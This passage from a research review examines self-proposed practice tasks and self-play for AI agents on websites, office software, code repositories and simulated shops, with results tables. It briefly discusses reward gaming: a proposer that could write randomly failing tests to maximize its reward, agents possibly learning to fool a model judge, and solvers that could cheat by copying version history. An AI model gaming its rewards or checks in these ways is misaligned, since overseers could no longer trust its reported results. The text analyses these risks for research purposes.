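Practice also helped when familiar software changed. Moving Calc to a different version, operating system or screen resolution cut performance by as much as a relative 51%. Three rounds of practice in the changed program produced relative gains of up to 145%. Scores in Calc were low from the start, so these percentages may represent only a modest number of tasks. Even so, a fixed set of training tasks would soon go out of date when software changes in these ways.

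The work was affordable but slow. Each training step used 16 tasks with eight attempts each, so 225 steps required 28,800 attempts per program. Writing the tasks cost about $30 per program and judging the attempts about $108, not counting the use of eight high-end graphics processors. Resetting the virtual machines took 5 to 10 minutes per step, so the researchers had to prepare the next set of machines in the background to keep the processors busy.

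### How much adapting the tasks adds

Xue and colleagues ran their two control experiments with UI-TARS in Impress, where it scored 31.1% before training. The table gives its test score after each round.

| Practice tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New each round, based on solve rates | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| New each round, without solve rates | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
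| First-round tasks repeated | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |

When the agent kept training on the first-round tasks, its score peaked early and then fell, which the researchers attribute to overfitting, where an agent adapts too closely to its training tasks. New tasks avoided this even when the proposer couldn't see the agent's results. They account for 5.3 points of the full 9.6-point gain, and showing the proposer the agent's solve rates accounts for the other 4.3.

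That 4.3-point advantage was already 4.4 points after the first round, and over the next two rounds the two versions improved by 6.5 and 6.6 points. The solve rates from the preliminary test of elementary tasks seem to have helped GPT-5 find the right level at the start. Continuing to adjust the tasks as the agent improved made no visible difference. A single measurement before training might have been enough, though nobody tested that version.

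This result comes from one model in one program, and 4.3 points is between four and five of the 107 test tasks. The reported scores are averages over three runs, which varied by about a point, but those runs appear to have repeated only the test. A second training run could have produced a score that differed by more than that.

A similar experiment on websites supports the same conclusion. In *Self-Guided Hierarchical Exploration for Generalist Foundation Model Web Agents*, Yang, Wang and colleagues extended PAE with a system called SAGE, which explores each website before training by following links from the homepage. A proposer then writes tasks based on what the exploration found and, in later rounds, on the agent's successes and failures. If the agent can't find an apple pie recipe that takes under 30 minutes, has more than four stars and has at least 50 likes, the proposer may drop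 the star requirement. If the agent succeeds reliably, the proposer adds conditions or joins two tasks. Some of the original tasks remain in training so that the agent keeps its basic skills.

For their control, Yang and colleagues kept the exploration but drew all tasks from the initial distribution. These are the results on a set of WebArena tasks with two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5VL:

| Model | Before practice | Tasks that don't adapt | Tasks that adapt |
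|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 9.4% | 24.5% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | 15.6% | 35.5% | 39.7% |

Adaptation helped both models on all five websites, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for Impress alone. But about 85% of the smaller model's improvement and 83% of the larger one's remained without adaptation. Some of that improvement came from how SAGE searches for successful actions and learns from them. Replacing this method with simple imitation of successes reduced the improvement by 1.9 and 2.8 points, somewhat less than removing adaptation did.

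These effects are much smaller than Voyager's 93% loss with random tasks, many of which were beyond the agent's reach. The control runs in Impress and on websites removed only the information about the learner, so a language model with information about the software still wrote plausible tasks. Together with the Minecraft results, these runs suggest that a proposer helps mostly by writing feasible and relevant tasks, and that following the learner's progress is a worthwhile but smaller improvement.

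Tasks on websites and in office programs also have fewer prerequisites than tasks in Minecraft. This could explain part of the contrast, but testing that would require an experiment in software with long chains of prerequisites.

The evidence on the second of the four questions is therefore fairly good. Adapting the tasks to the learner beats using a proposer that ignores the learner by a few points. Xue and colleagues come closest to testing the third question, whether a chosen difficulty adds anything beyond valid tasks. Their proposer without solve rates could still write valid tasks and did worse. But the instructions for each level of difficulty also control variety. For a mastered task, the prompt requires a harder task in a completely different scenario. Taking away the solve rates removes both signals, so some of the 4.3 points could be due to novelty. None of these experiments varies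 an interestingness judgement while holding difficulty constant, so they add no evidence on the fourth question beyond OMNI's.

Comparisons between whole systems are much less informative. Xue and colleagues report 44.5% for their method on the Impress tasks from OSWorld, compared with 31.9% for SEAgent and 20.4% for WebRL. The systems differ in their judges, training algorithms and length of training as well as in how they choose tasks. The lead over SEAgent is only about six of 47 tasks, and in KAlgebra SEAgent scored slightly higher, at 29% against 28%.

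### Older scores and newer agents

Several of these papers compare their agents with commercial models. WebRL scored 42.4%, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4-Turbo and 13.9% for GPT-4o on the same test. SAGE's larger agent beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena by 39.7% to 35.6%, but lost to it on WebVoyager by 47.5% to 50.5%. Those commercial models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since, so beating them no longer shows that a web agent is strong. Comparisons between two versions of the same agent stay useful for longer, although a stronger model might gain less from practice because it already has the basic skills.

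Newer work also shows that an agent can improve a great deal without inventing its tasks. *WebGym* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B, the same open model that Xue and colleagues used, on a large supplied set of web tasks. It reports that the model's success rate on held-out tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. Much like PAE, the method trains the agent to imitate only successful attempts. The 16.7-point gain is more than twice PAE's on WebVoyager, but the base models and tests differ, so the comparison can't show that supplied tasks are better. Given *WebGym*'s result, future self-proposing agents should have to beat the same model trained on a good existing task set.

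Newer systems have kept PAE's opening stage of imitation. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes training small models on live websites, starting with a limited set of attempts by a stronger open model, because small general-purpose models often lack the necessary knowledge of the web. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared different starting points for reinforcement learning and also stress that this warm-up matters. Unlike GPT-4 in Minecraft, a small web agent often has to learn the basics from a stronger model before it can benefit from tasks of any kind. This help is easy to overlook when a system is described as learning without human supervision.

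### Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Websites have no inventory like Minecraft's that shows whether a task succeeded. The evidence may be a confirmation message, a changed setting or an answer that only looks right. A proposer can also invent a task that nobody has written a check for. These systems therefore use models as judges, and the quality of the judge matters at least as much as the choice of tasks.

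Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of judging the agent's attempts. In the first, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a small program to check each task, for example by comparing the final web address with the correct one. It often made up the criterion, including addresses that did not exist, so most tasks became impossible to pass. In the second, the model judged after every step whether the agent had moved closer to its goal. It was too generous, and an agent that imitated the approved steps performed worse than before it practised. The third method, judging only the final outcome, worked best.

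SEAgent nevertheless improved with step-by-step verdicts. Sun and colleagues trained a model to judge its attempts, and that model read each whole attempt before marking any step. For PAE, Zhou and colleagues prompted a general model instead. The failure in PAE may therefore reflect a judge that wasn't good enough for a harder job, rather than a flaw in judging steps. No experiment has yet tested both judges in the same system.

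PAE's outcome judge disagreed with people on 8.6% of individual attempts, but its average scores for whole agents differed from theirs by only 1.7%, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge misses five of those successes but wrongly passes four failures. The judge reports 19 successes, close to the true 20, but four of those 19 attempts, about one in five, are failures that the agent then imitates.

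For training, the important figure is the judge's precision, the share of attempts it passed that actually succeeded. High overall agreement can hide low precision. Xue and colleagues compared their judge with OSWorld's rule-based checks on 1,444 attempts by four agents and found 87.5% agreement. For attempts by OpenAI's model o3, agreement was 89.4%, but precision was only 42.1%. Their figures imply that o3 succeeded in about 9% of its attempts, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed with the rules about 91% of the time. The rules can also be wrong, for instance by rejecting an unusual but correct solution, but probably not often enough to explain such low precision.

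The same judge did much better on the attempts used in training. On a sample of 288, it agreed with people 93.7% of the time. Its precision, the share of attempts it passed that were real successes, was 94.5% overall and 98.0%, 89.1% and 95.8% in the three successive rounds. Precision should have kept falling if the agent had been learning to fool the judge, but with about 96 attempts per round, a slow decline could go unnoticed. The final tests are more reassuring because almost all of them used rule-based checks that played no part in training.

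More information can make a judge more lenient. Xue and colleagues have their judge compare the program's state before and after an attempt. This raised overall agreement with the rules from 86.0% to 87.5%, mainly because the judge recognised more of the real successes, but precision fell for three of the four agents. Accepting more attempts may be worthwhile when successes are scarce, although the agent then also imitates more failed ones.

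Training a judge can help more than using a larger one. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on attempts by agents, including a limited number that people had labelled. It matched human verdicts 90% of the time, compared with 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75% for the same small model before training. The improvement was especially large in recognising impossible tasks, which a proposer that knows little about a website tends to produce. The training required some human labelling, so a loop that no longer needs people to write tasks may still need them to check results.

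Designers can also make the judge's work easier by restricting the tasks, as Voyager's did when they banned building. In their prompt to GPT-5, Xue and colleagues forbid vague wording, alternatives and flexible amounts, and require a single goal that a system can check without guessing. This probably helps explain why their judge was so much more reliable on training tasks than on OSWorld. In programming, an executable test can often replace the judge. A request to make a set of slides clearer has no such test, so under the prompt's rules the agent never practises it, however often users ask for it.

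## Controlled experiments in programming

In programming, tests can show whether a repair works, so researchers can study the choice of practice tasks without using a model as judge. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on tasks it set itself with the same model trained on human-written tasks from the same software projects, a comparison that is missing for websites and desktop software. The self-set tasks worked better throughout training. But rewarding the model for setting valid tasks of suitable difficulty worked barely better than rewarding it for setting valid tasks alone.

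### One model plants a bug and repairs it

Self-play SWE-RL needs only a ready-to-run packaged copy of each repository, the folder that holds a software project's code, tests and history. Nobody tells the model which tests exist or how to run them. One 32-billion-parameter model acts as both proposer and solver under different prompts, and its work in both roles updates the same weights.

Suppose the project is a calendar library. As proposer, the model explores the files, works out how to run the tests and picks some that pass. It then deletes the code for leap years from several files and removes the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it receives the damaged library and the removed tests, and must change the code until those tests pass. It gets no description of the bug in words.

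Before the solver sees a bug, an automatic procedure runs a series of consistency checks. The main ones are:

- enough of the chosen tests pass on the original code
- the bug changes a minimum number of files and makes a minimum number of tests fail
- removing or weakening tests hides at least some of those failures
- restoring any one of the damaged files makes at least one failing test pass

Without the last check, the model could reach the minimum number of files by adding harmless edits. To guard against cheating, the procedure also deletes the project's version history, from which the solver could copy the original code, and restores the original test files before grading.

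When a model plants a bug in working code, a repair exists even if the solver can't find it, because the code worked before. This avoids the problem Voyager had when it proposed crafting a copper sword, an item that doesn't exist in Minecraft. When the solver fails, its attempt leaves the code broken in a new way, and the system can set that version as another task. Wei and colleagues added these second-order bugs because they resemble the mistakes programmers make by accident, whereas deleted code mostly has to be rewritten from scratch.

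### A reward for hard but solvable bugs

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if any fail. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s, typically measured over eight attempts. This reward is −1 if the bug fails the consistency checks, −0.8 if every attempt or no attempt succeeds, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

| Outcome | Solve rate s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fails the checks | – | −1 |
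| No attempt succeeds | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 of 8 succeeds | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| 4 of 8 succeed | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 of 8 succeed | 0.875 | −0.575 |
| All 8 succeed | 1 | −0.8 |

The proposer does best when the solver succeeds only once, a success rate far below the 0.5 at which the variance s(1−s) peaks. Because the solver does better on easy bugs and the proposer does better on hard ones, Wei and colleagues expected the bugs to stay near the limit of the solver's ability.

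However, the proposer can't arrange for exactly one success in eight. If each attempt at a bug has probability p of succeeding, the average reward works out as:

average reward = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The last term accounts for the chance that all eight attempts fail. When p is 0.125, that chance is 34%, which lowers the average reward from 0.775 to about 0.16. The average peaks at about 0.37 when p is near 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. The average is almost flat for p between 0.2 and 0.3, so a proposer that receives one noisy number per bug will have trouble distinguishing a well-chosen difficulty from a slightly worse one.

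### Self-set bugs compared with human-written issues

Wei and colleagues tested the trained model on two sets of real software problems that people had described in words. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, or about 52 of 500 tasks, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 57 of 731. The practice tasks had contained no such descriptions, so the model had evidently learned something about repairing code that carried over to a different kind of request.

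The comparison model started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps in the same repositories, with the same settings. It practised on issues that people had written or selected, and it received the matching tests. These tasks resembled the benchmarks more closely, which gave it an advantage, but it stayed behind the self-play model on both. This is the best evidence so far that self-proposed tasks can substitute for human ones, at least where tests can check the work.

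Wei and colleagues show the lead in training curves but don't state its size. They estimate the statistical error of a paired comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points. One training run took 512 high-end graphics processors, so few groups could afford to repeat it.

It is also unclear why the self-set tasks did better. The self-play model could keep producing new bugs from a repository, while the supply of human issues was fixed. It also practised planting bugs, which requires working out how the parts of a project interact. Matching the number of distinct tasks in the two versions would show whether the model learned more from each of its own bugs or just had more of them to learn from.

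OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems in training. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. These faults affect absolute scores more than the difference between two versions of one model, since both versions started with the same knowledge and faced the same broken tasks.

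### Training on saved bugs

To test whether the evolving supply of bugs mattered, Wei and colleagues trained one version only to repair bugs. The bugs came from earlier self-play runs, with duplicate, invalid and unsolvable ones removed. This version did worse than full self-play, and they conclude that the task distribution has to evolve with the model.

The experiment can't establish that by itself, because the repair-only version also got no training in writing bugs. To plant a good bug, a model has to find which tests cover which code and break something that matters. Those skills could help with repairs even if the bugs never adapted to the solver. Training in writing bugs isn't enough alone, though, since a version trained only to write them got worse at solving issues. A better control would train a model to write bugs as usual but give it saved bugs to repair.

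Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, made a slightly different comparison on short Python functions. In one version, they froze the bug writer at its starting ability and trained only the repairer, so the bugs were new but didn't adapt. This version repaired 27.9% of test bugs, and full self-play repaired 29.1%. The gap is only about six of 508 bugs. It is also confounded, because only the frozen-writer version practised on realistic reference bugs, while the self-play version was again trained to write bugs.

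The proposer's instructions also mattered in Self-play SWE-RL. When prompted simply to produce bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Prompting it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. The best version mixed that prompt with another for searching the project's history and undoing past fixes. Human advice about what makes a useful bug therefore remained part of the curriculum, much as Voyager prompted GPT-4 to look for better materials and tools.

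### Why rewarding difficulty added so little

In their final ablation, Wei and colleagues removed the solve rate from the proposer's reward, which became +1 for any bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for any that didn't. Performance hardly changed, and they call the advantage of the full formula "slight and largely negligible".

This experiment keeps the validity checks and removes only the reward for difficulty, so it tests difficulty targeting more directly than the control runs in Impress do. The result weakens the case for rewarding a proposer according to solve rates, but how much depends on what happened to the bugs.

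The proposer may never have learned to control difficulty. It can learn from a solve rate that a bug was too hard but not why, and the rate is noisy. Wei and colleagues favour this explanation, and *AutoDataBench* supports it with the finding that frontier agents could seldom write tasks of a required difficulty. If the proposer could not control difficulty, both rewards would have produced similar bugs, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether difficulty matters. Alternatively, the full reward may have shifted the solve rates, but the solver learned no more from the better-chosen bugs. Comparing the solve rates under the two rewards would distinguish these explanations.

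The simpler reward also left some control over difficulty. The prompts still required changes to several files, and the same model both wrote and repaired the bugs, so what it treated as a substantial bug could change as it improved. Bugs that are too easy or too hard waste attempts but, as Wei and colleagues point out, do no harm. Real issues also vary widely in difficulty.

Solve rates seemed to help more in Impress, where Xue and colleagues included them in GPT-5's prompt. A model may be able to use a solve rate in its prompt even if it learns little from the same rate used as a reward.

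### When most of the bugs are too hard

Self-play can still fail because its tasks are too difficult. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built its own version of Self-play SWE-RL with a different model and only 101 starting issues. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 7.8 in the original experiment. Repeated evaluations of a model typically varied by about 1.3 points, so even this gain is uncertain. The original experiment used a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so it may have had more room to improve.

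Another reason may be that most generated bugs gave the training algorithm no mix of successes and failures to compare. In a diagnostic test, Liang and colleagues examined 63 generated bugs that had passed their validity checks, with four repair attempts at each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three. Only the remaining 13 bugs, or 21%, produced both a success and a failure.

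Liang and colleagues therefore added a stronger model as a teacher. If the student fails all four attempts at a bug and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student first imitates the teacher's repairs. The student then tries again, and reinforcement learning uses the bugs that it now fixes only some of the time and that the teacher still fixes more often. In a small check, three of five bugs that the student had always failed became usable after 12 steps of imitation. The full method reached 31.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 29.9% for a version that had a teacher but lacked this selection rule and kept the original reward for the bug writer.

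They also tested how much it helps to keep task selection up to date. One variant chose its tasks only before the imitation step. Another chose them using the gap between two frozen models rather than the gap between the teacher and the current student.

| Task selection | SWE-Bench Pro, round 1 | SWE-Bench Pro, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updated for the current student | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Not updated after imitation | 28.7% | 31.0% |
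| Gap between two frozen models | 28.2% | 30.8% |

Updating the selection raised scores by 0.7 to 2 points. These differences are no larger than those in Impress and on websites, and they are close to the variation between evaluations. In the first round, the variant that didn't update missed 42% of the suitable tasks, and 15% of the tasks it used no longer qualified. The advantage may therefore come from having more usable practice tasks rather than from targeting a particular difficulty. The experiment varied only how the system selected from a pool of bugs, so it did not test whether adapting the bug writer would help.

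In another test on the same benchmark, the student had a teacher that was slightly weaker overall. The teacher solved 192 of 688 problems, while the student solved 195 before training and 208 after. It seems a weaker teacher can still help if it solves some problems that the student doesn't, though 13 extra problems is a small gain.

### Self-play without real repositories

Self-play SWE-RL adapted its difficulty reward from Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025. In Absolute Zero, one model invents small programming problems and solves them, without drawing on a repository or a human-written problem set. A Python interpreter checks the answers. In one kind of problem, the model must predict a function's output for a given input, and the interpreter runs the function to get the correct answer.

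R-Zero, another system from 2025, applies a similar loop to mathematics. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero's proposer earns reward when the solver is uncertain and loses some of it for repetition. Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built Agent0, which adds a code interpreter that the solver can use while working. The proposer and solver in Agent0 start as copies of one model and then train separately.

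For each question, Agent0's solver gives ten answers. If p is the share that agree with the most common answer, the proposer's reward for uncertainty is:

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The proposer's reward is 1 when five of the solver's ten answers agree and 0.2 when nine agree. The reward rises if the solver uses the interpreter, up to a limit, and falls if a question resembles others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions with moderate agreement, treating the most common answer as correct. If six of ten answers share a mistake, training rewards the mistake. Xia and colleagues reduce this risk by giving less weight to questions with low agreement, but answers with high agreement can also be wrong.

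They compared the systems on two sizes of the open model Qwen3, using the average score on seven mathematics tests.

| Training | Interpreter | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| None | Yes | 44.2% | 53.2% |
| Absolute Zero | Yes | 46.4% | 52.6% |
| R-Zero | No | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Agent0 | Yes | 52.5% | 58.2% |

The interpreter accounts for part of Agent0's lead. Compared with an untrained model that had the same tool, Agent0 gained 8.3 points at the smaller model size and 5.0 at the larger. R-Zero gained 6.5 and 5.5 points without a tool. Absolute Zero gained 2.2 points at the smaller size and lost 0.6 at the larger. These figures all come from the team that built Agent0. The comparison includes only self-improving systems, so it doesn't show how the same models would have done after practice on human-written questions.

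### What a model can learn from an interpreter

Wei and colleagues argue that this kind of practice can teach only so much. In their example, a person with only a Python interpreter could master every detail of the language, but would never discover how a particular web server handles a lost connection or why its developers changed their approach. That knowledge is in the code and history of real projects. A model has an advantage over the person because it has been trained on a great deal of text, but practice cannot teach it a fact that is in neither the model nor the interpreter.

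Self-play in chess doesn't face this limit. AlphaZero, a 2017 game-playing system, reached superhuman strength from the rules alone because they determine everything that can happen in a game. Python's rules determine what a program does, but not which programs people need.

The argument is about knowledge, but practice can also help a model use the knowledge it already has more reliably. A model that finds the right method for an equation in one attempt out of five can learn to find it in four out of five without learning any new facts. This probably explains much of what R-Zero and Agent0 gained. But an agent that has to learn a company's rule for approving invoices can't discover it through better reasoning.

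Wei and colleagues did not test the argument by removing the repositories, but their comparison of prompts gives it some indirect support, since the most successful bugs drew on past changes to real projects. They also trained a specialist model on just 23 repositories related to the test problems. It did no better than a model trained on more repositories unrelated to those problems, probably because 23 projects offered too little variety. When Liang and colleagues used ten times as many real starting issues, their best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, but performance on a separate test of command-line work fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

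Documents can serve a similar purpose outside programming. In SPICE, a 2025 system, the proposer reads a document and writes a question with a reference answer. The solver does not see the document, so the proposer can ask a question that has a known answer but may be new to the solver. Wei and colleagues report that SPICE outperformed self-play without documents on general reasoning.

### Invalid tasks

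A proposer can earn its reward with tasks that teach the solver nothing. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Survive or Collapse*, using a system modelled on Absolute Zero. Their model wrote short Python programs and predicted what they would print. Before training, its accuracy was about 14%. A filter accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. They varied the rewards and then repeated the runs without the filter.

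| Answer used to reward the proposer | What the solver is rewarded for | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's real output | Giving the real output | 71% | 0.2% |
| The program's real output | Agreeing with its other answers | 67% | 0.2% |
| The proposer's own claim | Agreeing with its other answers | 67% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, even rewards based on the real output failed, because the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run, leaving the solver no stable answer to learn. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, it learned to repeat the same wrong answer. Within about 200 steps, its agreement was almost perfect, but it got almost everything wrong.

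To find out which failures came from Python, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language where every program has exactly one output. Solvers rewarded for producing the real output no longer collapsed without the filter, but those rewarded for agreement still did. The new language removed the ambiguous tasks but not the incentive to agree on a wrong answer.

Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling which tasks enter training matters more than the reward. That agrees with the result from Self-play SWE-RL, where validity mattered most. But their proposer's reward was one minus the solve rate, so it was highest for tasks that were never solved. Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL discourage such tasks. A reward with that penalty might have kept working longer without a filter, so the claim that no reward is enough applies only to the rewards Pu and colleagues tried.

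A partly effective filter can allow damage that some accuracy measures don't show. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, accuracy on new problems barely moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. When they let through 40%, accuracy on output prediction fell to 0.4%. An operator watching only the average over several kinds of problem would have missed this collapse, because that average was still slightly higher than before training.

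### Valid but unrealistic tasks

Tests can show that a bug breaks a program, but not that a programmer would make it. Choi and colleagues measured the consequences of this limitation with 127 programming tasks, each in four versions. People planted the bug in one version and edited a model's faulty program in another. In the other two, the bug was a model's own error.

The bug writer received a reward when the repairer succeeded at an intermediate rate. As intended, the bugs became harder for a fixed repairer, and the repairer got better at a fixed set of bugs. On realistic bugs, the repairer's performance improved early in training and then declined, most of all on bugs that people had written or edited. The practice became less useful even though the difficulty targeting worked.

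Choi and colleagues address this problem by anchoring practice to 900 reference bugs. The repairer sometimes practises on these bugs, and the bug writer earns extra reward when its changes resemble them. Alone, each measure raised the average repair rate from 29.1% to 29.5% or 30.9%, but together they raised it to 36.1%. A set of only 50 reference bugs also helped.

Most of that gain was on models' errors. On bugs that people had planted, the rate rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, which is about two more bugs out of 127. The reference bugs also came from the same four sources as the test, though from different programming tasks, so the system had information about the kinds of mistakes to expect. A company could use its own past bug reports as the reference set, but it would have to decide which bugs represent the work it wants done. That choice affected what the model learned in these experiments,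 where a reference set of only human bugs gave the best result on human bugs and a worse one on models' errors.

### Tasks that only look varied

Systems without outside material also tend to run short of new kinds of questions. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds of training, with scores drifting back towards those of the untrained model. R-Zero's questions can look different while requiring the same reasoning. For example, a question about trains and one about water tanks may require the same equation. R-Zero's penalty for repetition misses this if it compares only the wording. The paper's own method compares the skills that questions require, and the model trained with it kept improving for five rounds.

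*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) similarly concludes that the proposer settles early on a few question templates that reliably make the solver fail or give inconsistent answers, and that standard measures of variety don't detect this narrowing. In Pu and colleagues' stable runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs late in training qualified for the pool of practice tasks. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly by practising on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stagnated.

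Wei and colleagues explain why a reward for difficulty can encourage this narrowing. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the proposer can keep earning a high reward by adding digits as the solver improves, and it never has to set any other kind of problem. In a repository, it could do the same by hiding one type of bug more and more thoroughly, or by combining several moderately hard bugs into a single task. A proposer that controls the tests could even write one that fails at random with the probability that maximizes its reward, leaving the solver no way to improve its results.

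They did not see a proposer adopt the random-failure strategy, but they did see other kinds of collapse. When asked to describe its bugs in ordinary language, the model copied the tests, contradicted itself and converged on the same few patterns. Long training runs also became unstable and produced gibberish, for reasons they couldn't identify.

More self-play generally produces a stronger chess player, but Wei and colleagues argue that a proposer should not be trained all the way to its best strategy, because that strategy may leave the solver with nothing useful to learn. They recommend tying the proposer's tasks to large, varied collections of real code or documents and keeping it close to its original instructions. The proposer can still learn to pass the validity checks and judge difficulty a little better, but it then has to get most of its sense of what makes a task worthwhile from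 its earlier training and from the people who write its prompt.

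## Controlled experiments with business tools and company documents

In programming, a proposer can build its checks from tests that people have already written. A shop's order system or a law firm's files usually have no such tests, so the proposer has to write the check as well as the task. Agents have improved this way in simulated shops and apps. One system, Preping, also fills a gap left by the experiments on websites and in code by leaving the model unchanged. Voyager did the same, but Preping saves what it learns as short written advice rather than programs.

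### A task that carries its own check

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) used one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, both to write tasks and to attempt them. The model first tries out the tools and looks up records. It then writes an instruction, a short program that checks the result, a solution that should pass the check, and three failure cases, which are plausible attempts that should fail it. In PAE, an earlier system with the same first author, the proposer wrote only an instruction. An automatic filter runs the solution and the failure cases, and keeps the task only if the solution passes and every failure case fails. Otherwise it returns the error to the model, which can revise the task.

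In a version of the experiment without failure cases, the model wrote a task in which a customer wants to exchange a green steel water bottle for a glass one. The task's check tested only whether the order's status had changed to show a modified item, so it would accept an exchange for the wrong bottle as well as the intended solution. The full filter would reject this task if one of the failure cases picked the wrong bottle, because the check would accept that case.

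The filter can't catch a mistake that all the parts share. Suppose the model improves the check so that it compares the item, the replacement and the payment method, and each failure case gets one of these wrong. The task then goes into training. But suppose also that the shop's staff manual forbids exchanges of clearance stock, the green bottle was on clearance, and the order software doesn't enforce the rule. Training would then reward an agent for making the exchange but not for correctly refusing it. This second case is invented, and Zhou and colleagues report no example like it, but their filter never compares a task with company policy.

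The filter rejects most of the tasks a small model writes. In the simulated shop, 47.7% of tasks had a check that ran. Only 9.5% passed when the filter also required a working solution, and 5.2% when it required failure cases too. One of the researchers labelled 50 attempts by hand for each version of the filter. Requiring a solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist, but it led to more wrong passes, because a check that accepts everything will also accept the solution. When failure cases were added, there were no wrong passes in the sample.

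Many impossible tasks still got through. One asked the agent to return a smart thermostat without giving any information about the customer's account. The model that wrote the solution had looked up the order number, but the agent was given only the instruction. Like PAE's impossible tasks, such tasks waste attempts but don't teach the agent anything wrong.

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from Alibaba, finds a solution before writing the task. A model explores the software, and a later step writes a request that the recorded actions fulfil. Those actions become the reference solution, and an agent replays them to confirm that they work. A task can therefore be too hard for the agent to solve from the instruction alone and still have a solution, as a planted bug does. A written profile of the software's main objects and operations guides the exploration,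 and users can specify the tasks' difficulty and style.

Zhai and colleagues report that the agent adapts faster than it does with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison also includes their methods for reusing past experience and crediting individual actions, so it doesn't isolate the value of the self-written tasks. A recorded route through an order system can break the clearance rule just as easily as a written solution.

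### What the checked tasks taught

Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 tasks that the model had written in each of four environments, then tested it on existing tasks. Two environments simulate customer service for a shop and an airline, where the agent talks to a customer and changes a database. The other two involve calculation tools and a set of made-up web pages. In a second experiment, the small model wrote the tasks but learned by imitating a larger model's attempts, those of Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives success rates, with PAE's simpler method for comparison.

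| Environment | Untrained | PAE, own attempts | Checked tasks, own attempts | PAE, teacher's attempts | Checked tasks, teacher's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Web pages | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 50.0% |
| Shop | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% | 30.1% | 32.2% |

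Without a teacher, the average score almost doubled, but more than 60% of the gain came from the web pages, and the two business environments improved by only 4.1 and 1.7 points. In the shop, replacing PAE's tasks with checked ones added 3 to 5 points, while learning from the teacher's attempts added 14 to 16. A company with access to a stronger model would therefore gain more from having it demonstrate the work than from improving the tasks.

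The agent mostly learned procedures specific to particular tools, such as asking for the customer's email address and postcode before looking up an account. Training one model on all four environments brought no overall benefit. In the calculation environment, extra attempts at the same 200 tasks slightly lowered the test score, while extra attempts at 800 tasks raised it steadily.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their 800 calculation tasks with 800 based on human-written examples. People wrote five examples for each set of tools, and the model used detailed documentation to produce variations. Training on these tasks gave higher test scores. Self-play SWE-RL found the opposite, with self-set bugs giving better results than human-written issues. But Zhou and colleagues modelled their examples on the test tasks and selected for moderate difficulty, so the higher scores can't show that people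 are better at inventing practice tasks in general.

None of this tests an automatic curriculum in the full sense. The task writer stayed fixed and never saw how the agent was doing.

### Practising before the first request

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *PREPING*, asked whether an agent could prepare for unfamiliar software before anyone gave it a task there. Their system closely resembles Voyager. A single frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.2, proposes practice tasks, attempts them and checks the results. It sets itself 100 tasks in ten batches and turns the useful attempts into short pieces of advice, which it reads when it starts real work.

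The proposer keeps a record that the agent never sees. It lists past tasks, the tools they used and why any failed, along with facts about the environment. In one run, the proposer recorded that a task to add song number 555 to a playlist was impossible because the song didn't exist. Voyager made the same mistake when it proposed crafting a copper sword, but here the proposer can learn from the reason for the failure.

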